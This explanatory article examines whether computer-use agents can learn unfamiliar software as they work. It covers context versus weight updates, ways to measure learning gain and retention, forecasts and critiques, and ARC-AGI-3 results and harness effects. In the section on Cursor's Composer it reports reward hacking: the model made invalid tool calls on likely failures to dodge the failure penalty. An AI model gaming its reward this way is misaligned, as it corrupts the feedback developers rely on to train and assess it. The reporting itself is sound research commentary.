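# Can AI agents learn unfamiliar software as they work? The evidence to December 2026

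## How a computer-use agent works and where it can learn

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop: it acts, sees the result and acts again until the task ends. A computer-use agent does this through the same interface people use. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, and sometimes it has a command line as well. Because most software is operated through a screen, one agent can in principle use almost any program, including programs that were not in its model's training data. No developer can train a model on every company's in-house accounting tool or every laboratory's analysis package. An agent's usefulness therefore depends heavily on whether it can learn an unfamiliar program while working in it, and researchers spent much of 2026 trying to measure this.

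### One task in an unfamiliar program

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to display the hydrogen bonds in a protein and save the picture, using a molecular viewer that is unfamiliar to the model. The model receives the request and a screenshot. It replies with text that includes an instruction in a fixed format, such as to click at a certain point or type certain letters. Lambert explains in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that a model can only produce text, so separate software has to carry out the instruction and feed the result back. This software, called the harness, moves the mouse, takes a new screenshot and passes it to the model. Each such cycle is called a step.

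The agent might start by opening a Tools menu, finding no entry about hydrogen, and trying "Structure analysis" as the nearest match. A dialog appears with a distance limit and an Apply button. The agent clicks Apply and nothing happens. It changes the distance limit and clicks again, with no effect. After a few more steps, it discovers that this viewer draws bonds only for a molecule that is already selected. It selects the protein, clicks Apply, and dashed lines appear. It saves the picture and ends the run.

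At each step, according to *Work Agents* (2026), an agent must identify the relevant control, locate it on the screen, and decide what to do next from the resulting state. That decision depends on memory of the earlier steps. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) writes the agent's information at step t as a history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model chooses its next action based on that whole history, so the agent can still use the record of its two useless clicks on Apply when it looks for another explanation.

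The agent decides when to stop, and it may stop without having completed the task. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), a second model judged each run from the task instruction and the last five screenshots, because earlier work had found that judges given the full record could overlook important details.

An agent can often replace a series of clicks with a single command, if it knows the command. *OS-Wizard* (2026), a system for collecting training data in specialist programs, gives the example of a hydrogen-bond task much like the chemist's, where one command in the program's own language replaces many interface actions. OS-Wizard's data collector got its knowledge of such commands from documentation and tutorials, and the researchers then trained models on 10,919 recorded runs. Those models improved, but they learned during training, before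 anyone gave them work to do.

### What can change while the agent works

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. They don't change in ordinary use, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual cycle, in which a company may collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and then release it, but the model learns nothing from its users between releases.

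Anything new must therefore reach the model through its context, the text and images it receives at a given step. In-context learning happens when something in the context changes the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. The chemist's agent learns this way when it moves on to a second protein in the same session and selects it before clicking Apply.

The context has a limited length, and screenshots fill it quickly. A harness can make room by compaction, which replaces older steps with a summary. If the summary leaves out the point about selection, the agent may well have to rediscover it. The agent can guard against this by writing notes to a file. It can also save a skill file, which holds instructions, and sometimes code, for a kind of task. Or it can write a tool, such as a short script that selects the protein, draws the bonds and exports the image, so that the next similar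 job takes one step. Whatever the harness keeps from one task to the next is the agent's persistent state.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of linked professional assignments, gives a rule that covers changes to the weights and to the persistent state together:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the persistent state. The experience e consists of records such as actions and their results, with any feedback or reward that came with them. U is the procedure that turns the old weights and state into the new ones, and n counts updates, each of which may draw on many steps. For an agent with frozen weights the rule reduces to

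Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

so that only s changes. This is the normal case for current agents. The benchmark's own trials, on 17 combinations of model and harness, kept the weights fixed in every one. Everything such an agent has learned on the job sits in files and records outside the model, and an administrator could erase it by emptying a folder. A run that starts with nothing kept from earlier tasks is a stateless run, and the difference that kept experience makes to the same system's score is its gain.

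When *Continual Learning Exam* applies the rule to single steps, s includes the current context, so the same formula describes learning between two clicks and between two tasks. The two differ in whether the harness keeps the lesson after the task ends. The state of the program is not part of s. If the agent leaves the viewer open with the protein already selected, the next job will go faster even though the agent has learned nothing.

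Humans design most of the procedure U. *Continual Learning Exam* places products such as Claude Cowork and Codex near the bottom of a five-tier scale of learning autonomy because their developers decide how memory and skills work, though the agent has some choice about what to keep.

### Ways of keeping experience

In the simplest method, the harness puts the raw record of earlier attempts into the context, including what the agent saw and how each attempt turned out. This requires no judgement about what was important, but the record soon outgrows the context, and the designer must then either drop the oldest attempts or stop adding new ones.

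Other methods compress the record into written lessons. In Reflexion, introduced by Shinn and colleagues in 2023, the model writes down what went wrong after a failure, and the harness supplies that text on the next try. ReasoningBank, a later system, extracts short strategies from both successes and failures and retrieves those that seem relevant to a new task. The chemist's agent might store "select the molecule before applying anything". A lesson like that takes up little context, but a mistaken one will mislead the agent whenever it is retrieved.

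Agent Workflow Memory finds sequences of actions that recur across past runs and stores them as routines, with blanks in place of the particular file names and values. It gives the agent the relevant routine when a similar task comes up.

Skill files do a similar job in a more general form, and the agent can load a skill's full text into its context only when a task needs it. People write many skill files by hand. An agent that works well with a handwritten file has shown that it can follow the instructions, but not that it could have discovered them itself.

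The remaining option is to update the weights θ during deployment, so that experience takes up no context. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared this with the raw record under matched conditions, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks from four environments, including one code repository and one database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Without adaptation, the model's average success rate was 28.8%. The best way of replaying past attempts raised it to 49.4%. Adding a form of reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards whichever of several attempts scored above average, raised it to 51.6%.

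So in this test, most of the improvement came from the context. Agents with past attempts in view looked fewer things up, but they also often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. The weight updates partly restored both habits. The result may not hold for much larger models. The agents also received a graded outcome after every attempt, which office software rarely provides. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, on an adversarial instruction-following task, in which weight updates beat in-context learning.

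### Why few products update their weights

The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. A neural network stores what it has learned in shared weights, so training it on something new can overwrite earlier learning. An agent that trained itself on the molecular viewer might become worse at using spreadsheets, and the loss would go unnoticed until it next used one.

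How much a model forgets depends on how it is trained. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), forgetting grows with how far an update moves the model, and updates restricted to a small set of added parameters move it less. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, adds that reinforcement learning on the model's own current outputs causes less forgetting than training on data from elsewhere. Forgetting may therefore be a weaker reason to freeze the weights than it used to be. But *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that updating the weights also requires training infrastructure, and that every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety testing. These requirements would remain even if forgetting were solved, as would the risk, raised by Transformer, that malicious users could teach a model to misbehave. Adapting what surrounds a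 fixed model is much easier, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) lists several ways to do it, including document retrieval, external memory and compressed context.

Among commercial products, the closest to an exception is Cursor's coding assistant. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains its Composer model on the behaviour of its users. The company collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty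 for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, a later version of Composer, rivals GPT-5.5 at coding. But even a five-hour update cycle still falls short of learning a program as the agent works. The weights stay fixed during each task, and each update pools the experience of many users, so one company's unusual software would have little effect on the model. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would come closer.

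The maker of Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a Chinese model whose name suggests something similar, has announced a schedule of two to four new versions a month (心月, 2026, *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线*), but frequent releases do not by themselves amount to learning from use. According to Lawfare, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use by early 2026, and none appears to have announced one between then and the start of December 2026. This is somewhat uncertain because outsiders have little information about how often companies change the models they serve. Still, the safest assumption about a frontier agent at work in late 2026 is that θ stays fixed and learning happens through changes to s.

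### Recall, transfer and learning

An agent can succeed in a program that is new to its user for different reasons, which are hard to tell apart by watching the agent work.

The agent may recall the program from its training data. If that data included the viewer's manual, the agent might type the correct command at the first step, before anything on the screen could have suggested it. Recall is likely with popular software and much less likely with specialist tools. *OS-Wizard* observes that records of people using such tools are scarce and that general-purpose models know little about how to use them correctly.

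An agent may instead transfer habits from other programs. Menus are usually at the top, a grey button usually means that some condition is unmet, and Ctrl+Z undoes a mistake almost everywhere. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* relies on this kind of transfer. It tested one agent design in four programs that the researchers had written for four workshop competitions, including a program for exploring and selecting regions of a 3D scene. The agent used the same system prompt and the same set of mouse and keyboard actions in all four. The model could hardly have recalled these programs, because they had only just been written. But it did receive each program's instructions, so it did not have to rely on habit alone.

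Learning unfamiliar software means acquiring something that only that software, or material about it, could teach. Mirtaheri and colleagues give as examples the idioms of one codebase, the conventions of one database and the behaviour of particular interfaces. An agent that has learned how a database is organised can answer later questions with far fewer queries. In the molecular viewer, the agent had to learn that Apply does nothing without a selection.

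Most real runs mix all three. The chemist's agent knew from training what a hydrogen bond is, and it found the dialog using habits that work in any program with menus. It learned only one thing from the viewer, that something must be selected before clicking Apply. If the same agent starts the next morning with an empty context and no notes, it will find the dialog as easily as before but may well click Apply with nothing selected.

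## What is claimed and what would count as evidence

People who say that AI agents can now learn new software may mean any of four things:

- Operation: the agent can get work done in a program it has never met.
- Learning: it can find out how that particular program works, from documentation or by exploring, in the course of a task.
- Retention: it keeps what it found out and does better on later tasks as a result.
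- Reliability: it does all this consistently enough that someone can leave it alone.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. An agent may operate a program without learning it, by relying on habits from other programs. The chemist's agent operated the molecular viewer and learned to use it, but one saved picture is almost no evidence of retention or reliability.

### Who claims what

The most ambitious forecast, and one of the oldest, comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Its chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* predicted something like a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arrival, who hasn't yet read the company's documents or talked to the team. He suggested that a very long context might fix this, because the model could read all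 that material before starting. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, had already used a dictionary and grammar materials in its context to learn a language absent from the internet. The predicted worker would use the company's software and work alone on a project for weeks, so the forecast covers all four claims.

Anthropic claimed much less in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a screen. It had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. *Developing a computer use model*, published by Anthropic, reports that the researchers were surprised by how rapidly Claude generalised from these, and that they saw it retry when it met an obstacle. They wanted Claude to be able to use essentially any software, which is the operation claim. Anthropic also acknowledged Claude's limits. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a set of tasks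 in ordinary desktop programs, where people generally score 70–75%. It also accidentally stopped the screen recording during one demonstration, and all the footage was lost.

In 2025, two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. You would tell such an agent to do your taxes, and it would search your email and online orders for receipts, chase missing invoices, ask you about doubtful cases and submit the form. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that June, Patel put even odds on an agent doing a small business's taxes this way by 2028.

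OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, touch on all four, but unevenly. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the world's best at computer use, able to install and test software by itself and to work directly in specialist scientific programs. On learning, it quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Kamradt reported a step change in how efficiently the model learned to solve new environments.

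The evidence on retention is thinner. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes as its context fills up and search the earlier material, whereas older models had to rely on repeated summaries. Early testers at Latent Space found that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. Both reports concern long sessions, so they don't show whether an agent does next week's task better because of this week's. OpenAI also says that users can delegate with greater confidence, but Astra scores only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench in the company's own tables, so it still gets a lot of work wrong. In an interview that Willison excerpted in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, suggested that an agent should be like an employee or intern you would hire. He thought the agents of the time fell well short of that standard.

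### What the sceptics dispute

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a high score means little until we know how much training and practice it took. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies the idea to agents by counting the actions they need in an environment they have never seen. Chollet's definition leaves open whether agents can learn a program, but adds the question of how efficiently they do so. An agent that needs 300 clicks to discover the viewer's selection rule has learned it, but much less efficiently than a chemist who needs five.

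Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that models don't retain what they learn. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to help produce his podcast, and they never improved with practice as his human editors did. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were. He agreed that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph of a shared essay and showed the model the result, its next suggestions got better. But that understanding was gone by the end of the session, and summaries preserved too little of it. Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a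 person does.

Patel applied the argument to software in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He noted that an industry was building practice environments to teach models to navigate a browser or use Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need, and he argued that all this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. That seems to me too strong an inference from what labs buy. They may buy these environments because it is cheaper to teach Excel once, in training, than to have millions of agents work it out separately.

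In a comment on the June essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning does much the same. On this view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but these are differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Another reply is that models may not need to change their weights at all. Patel himself raised this possibility on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, saying that if a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could hold those six months in its context. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagrees. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations need continual updating.

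On 13 November 2026 Patel said he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* gives two reasons for the change, the rapid growth in AI results in mathematics and the growing share of AI research that AI does. In both fields, a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that models are still less productive because they lack some learning capabilities. He wrote that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". So he hasn't withdrawn the 2025 argument, but he now expects automated research to remove the limitation much sooner.

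In the same reply, Patel said people still master an unseen video game far faster than AI. That seems to conflict with Kamradt's verdict on Astra two months earlier, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are small, turn-based puzzles, unlike most commercial games. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, who is far from the most bullish forecaster, expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027.

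### Testing for novelty and learning

Six tests follow from the four claims. The operation claim has to be tested on a program that the model did not encounter in training. Researchers can write a new program, use a private one or disguise a familiar one. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) disguises a database of Amazon product reviews by giving its tables and columns obscure names and storing prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that knows databases well would still have to discover these details.

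Novelty is a matter of degree. *ARC-AGI-3* tests for it by checking whether one computer program can solve two of its games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too alike. Office programs share so many menus and dialogs that they would often look alike by any such standard. This overlap makes learning harder to demonstrate, but it doesn't weaken the operation claim, which allows an agent to use old habits.

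An agent that succeeds by recalling what it learned about a program in training has not shown whether it can use unfamiliar software. If scores fell sharply when researchers switched to a newly written program, that would be direct evidence against the claim that agents can operate unfamiliar software.

The learning and retention claims need a comparison with stateless runs on the same tasks. For learning within a single task, the equivalent is to withhold the manual or the record of what the agent has already tried. Over N tasks, the gain is

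G = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ,experience − sᵢ,stateless)

where sᵢ is the score on task i. Here is an invented example with scores out of 100:

| System | Stateless score | Score with experience | Gain | Gain as a share of the room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | 15 | 25% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 90 | 95 | 5 | 50% |

System A has learned. System B is better than A and probably the one to choose, but its score shows no learning. Subtracting the stateless scores also guards against the common mistake of treating easier tasks as evidence of learning. If an agent scores 40, 50 and 60 on three successive tasks and its stateless scores are the same, its scores rose because the tasks got easier.

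Asawa and colleagues use the same difference for each problem, but they add the differences up over a series instead of averaging them. To compare fields with different scoring scales, they then use a normalised gain:

ĝ = (r̄_experience − r̄_stateless) / (r_max − r̄_stateless)

Here r̄ is an average score and r_max is the highest average possible. The last column of the table shows this measure, which ranks C above A even though C gained fewer points. A published gain of 25% may therefore mean either 25 points or a quarter of the possible improvement.

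A gain of zero is evidence against learning only if there was something to learn. Asawa and colleagues therefore require each series of problems to have room for improvement, a hidden structure that the problems share, and feedback from which an agent could infer that structure. Two or three experts in the field checked each series against these requirements. The gain can also be negative if old notes mislead the agent. Chance can move a score by several points, so they averaged five runs of most systems, possibly with the problems in different orders.

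### Testing against people, time and change

Comparing an agent with a person shows whether it learns as efficiently. For software, the comparison should be with a competent person who has never used the program, because an expert's speed reflects years of practice. The result also depends on what is counted. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without adding to its count. If an agent needs ten times as many actions as a beginner, that is strong evidence against the idea that it learns as people do. It may still learn well enough to be useful, particularly if its actions are cheap to run.

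To test retention, researchers must end the session, clear the context, give the agent other work and then bring it back to the program. They must also reset the program, because a molecule left selected from the last session could be mistaken for something the agent remembered. If the agent then does no better than in a stateless run, it has retained nothing useful. This is the test most relevant to Patel's complaint.

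Retention alone could mean that the agent has saved an answer and copied it, so tests should also measure transfer to a changed case. In the Amazon database, the agent answers 40 questions and may spend up to 15 exploratory queries on each, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns. An agent that understood the database should keep what still holds and check the rest. The claim becomes doubtful if the gain disappears after a small change, or if the agent does worse than an agent new to the database because it relies on its old notes.

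Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts to separate what an agent carries over from what it relearns. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has had no feedback on the new version and must rely on what it already knew. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow. An agent with high plasticity and no stability relearns quickly after each change but carries little over from earlier versions.

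Reliability requires repeated success. If an agent completes a job 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of completing ten in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To have a 90% chance of completing all ten, it would need to succeed about 99% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, so it is important to repeat each task instead of trying many tasks once. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in five may have the ability, but no one could leave it to do the job unsupervised. The kind of failure also matters, since deleting a recording that may be irreplaceable is worse than leaving a spreadsheet unfinished.

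### What a sudden rise means

On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from below 1% in March 2026 to almost 100% in September. The model may have acquired a new ability, as people often suggest by calling a jump like this "emergence", but there are at least three other explanations.

A threshold in the scoring can produce a sudden jump in results. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent must get every one right. If its success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing the whole task rises from about 12% to 67%. Counting only completed tasks makes this look like a breakthrough, while giving credit for each correct step would show a modest improvement. The jump still matters to a user who needs finished work, but the agent's ability may have improved steadily.

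Training on similar tasks can have the same effect. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in a benchmark, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model could solve such puzzles, but it needed to work out much less on the spot than the designers had assumed.

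The harness may also have improved. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of repairs to real software, and 14–23% inside an agent system called Devin. In OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 run, Astra used a harness with two changed settings, which OpenAI says were not aimed at the benchmark. Running an older model in the new harness would show how much such changes contribute. A better harness can help an agent learn, but the ability then belongs to the whole system, and a new model in an old harness may not show the same jump. The evidence for a new ability is strongest when scores also rise on newly made tasks, in an unchanged harness and under graded scoring.

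## Experiments in invented games with hidden rules

It is hard to be sure that a real program is new to a model, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. Invented games avoid most of this problem, because their designers can make up the rules, withhold the instructions and keep the games off the internet. They can also record every move. Anything an agent knows about the rules by the end almost certainly came from playing.

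A new commercial game is a weaker test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so the model may have known a lot about how the original worked.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which set up its own studio to write them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No one explains the rules or the goal. At launch, models received a prompt containing little more than an instruction to win the game and a note that each reply would carry over to the next turn.

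The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". According to *ARC-AGI-3*, players need only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and things that act with a purpose. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones, so a player who forgets the rules of level 2 will probably fail on level 5.

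ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, which means sending those games to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to retain no data but accepts that some of this "semi-private" set may leak over time. It reserves the other 55 for a competition and shares them with very few people.

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, once each, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. This is why the foundation says that humans score 100%. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145 (42%) finished the game. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two out of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates from the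 play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, the median number among players who completed that level. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An agent that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 60 scores 11%. The test stops an agent at five times the baseline, so the slowest possible success, at 100 actions, earns 4%. An agent that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere in the game. (The formula as printed allows up to 132% for a level, although the paper's text gives the limit as 115%.)

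Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first three of five gets at most 40%, however quickly it played. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

This method penalizes slow learning heavily. An agent that finished every level of every game would score only 11% if it took three times as many actions as people do. The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because it excludes everyone who got stuck.

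### The early failures

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% when the benchmark opened on 25 March 2026. The foundation then made its human baseline more lenient, because it had been comparing models with the second-best player on each level, and one lucky run could set the standard. In the April version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%.

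Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize went through 160 replays to find out why. It had coding agents search the logs for mistakes, then checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what a control did without working out its purpose in the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another key dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

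Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, which hurt their performance. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout and used its actions to test rules that didn't apply. The models would probably have done better if they had been slower to assume that the new games resembled familiar ones.

Finally, a model could win a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 was working from the false theory that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still won in 37 actions. This early success made the error harder to correct. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

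### How much was the harness to blame?

OpenAI looked into the low scores in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol got only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves.

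OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other used compaction to summarise old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with only a sixth as much output. This casts doubt on some of the earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize had noticed that GPT-5.5 would state the right idea and then go back over what sort of game it was playing, which might well happen when a model no longer has access to its own reasoning.

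According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, as long as every customer can use them and testers report them. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

The visual format was another obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, as closely as spatial puzzles allow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The foundation had argued that perception was not the problem, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game with a harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model run Python code over its record of past frames, which may have made the frames easier to read. On another public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness.

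The models of early 2026 could therefore learn more than their scores suggested, but not reliably when they were given a stream of coloured grids and most of their reasoning was deleted.

### GPT-6 Astra

Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and beat five public games that no model had beaten before. Then in September, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results on the semi-private games in two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort:

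| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, with retained reasoning and compaction, the two features that had helped Sol in July. In the games that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs took less than a third of the time and used about half the tokens.

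Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the gap comes from what stayed in its context. Much of what it learned about a game must have been in reasoning that it hadn't put into its notes. When that reasoning was preserved, the amount of effort Astra put into each move made little difference. A business that builds an agent around Astra but keeps only the visible messages could lose much of the model's ability to learn. The business also can't check what Astra has learned by reading its notes, because OpenAI keeps the reasoning hidden.

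Oddly, in the table, Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. That harness kept Astra's notes but not its private reasoning, so perhaps Astra did more of its thinking in the notes when reasoning was off. This is only a guess, and ARC Prize reports single runs, so chance may have played a part.

People often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score in the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that same harness. That is still a very large improvement in under two months.

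In the adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could solve the games. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers earned about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

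Other companies soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* shows Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October 2026, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, but these are probably adapter results, since GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%.

Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier set of static puzzles, so skill at working out a pattern from examples isn't enough to do well in these games. A business that chooses a cheap model for its agents may find that the model can't learn an unfamiliar interface as Astra can.

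### Notation and tools

In the standard harness, Astra developed a shorthand for its notes. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, an ordered plan for changing the parts coloured 8 and 10. In another game, it wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` to record the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize had seen similar shorthand from other models, but found Astra's more precise and compact. The notes contain rules and plans as well as positions, which is good evidence that Astra was working from a model of the game rather than simply trying moves.

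ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it write and run code. Astra built different tools for different games. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat once it had learned how fighting worked. It then wrote a third to predict how patrols would move and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. The human testers had neither code nor a notepad, so the PRO-LONG results can't show whether Astra learns better than people do.

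ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, and the real world is messier. An agent that has worked out what a control does in these games can rely on it, but an office program may respond differently from one day to the next because a colleague has changed a setting. The games also don't test whether an agent retains what it learns between sessions, since its notes last for only one game.

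### Did training on similar games cause the jump?

In its official scores, the foundation tries to discount gains from training on lookalike games, which it calls domain-specific overfitting. But it can't inspect the training data, and the format had been public for months when Opus 5 and Astra appeared.

The best evidence that such training mattered comes from Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

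Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

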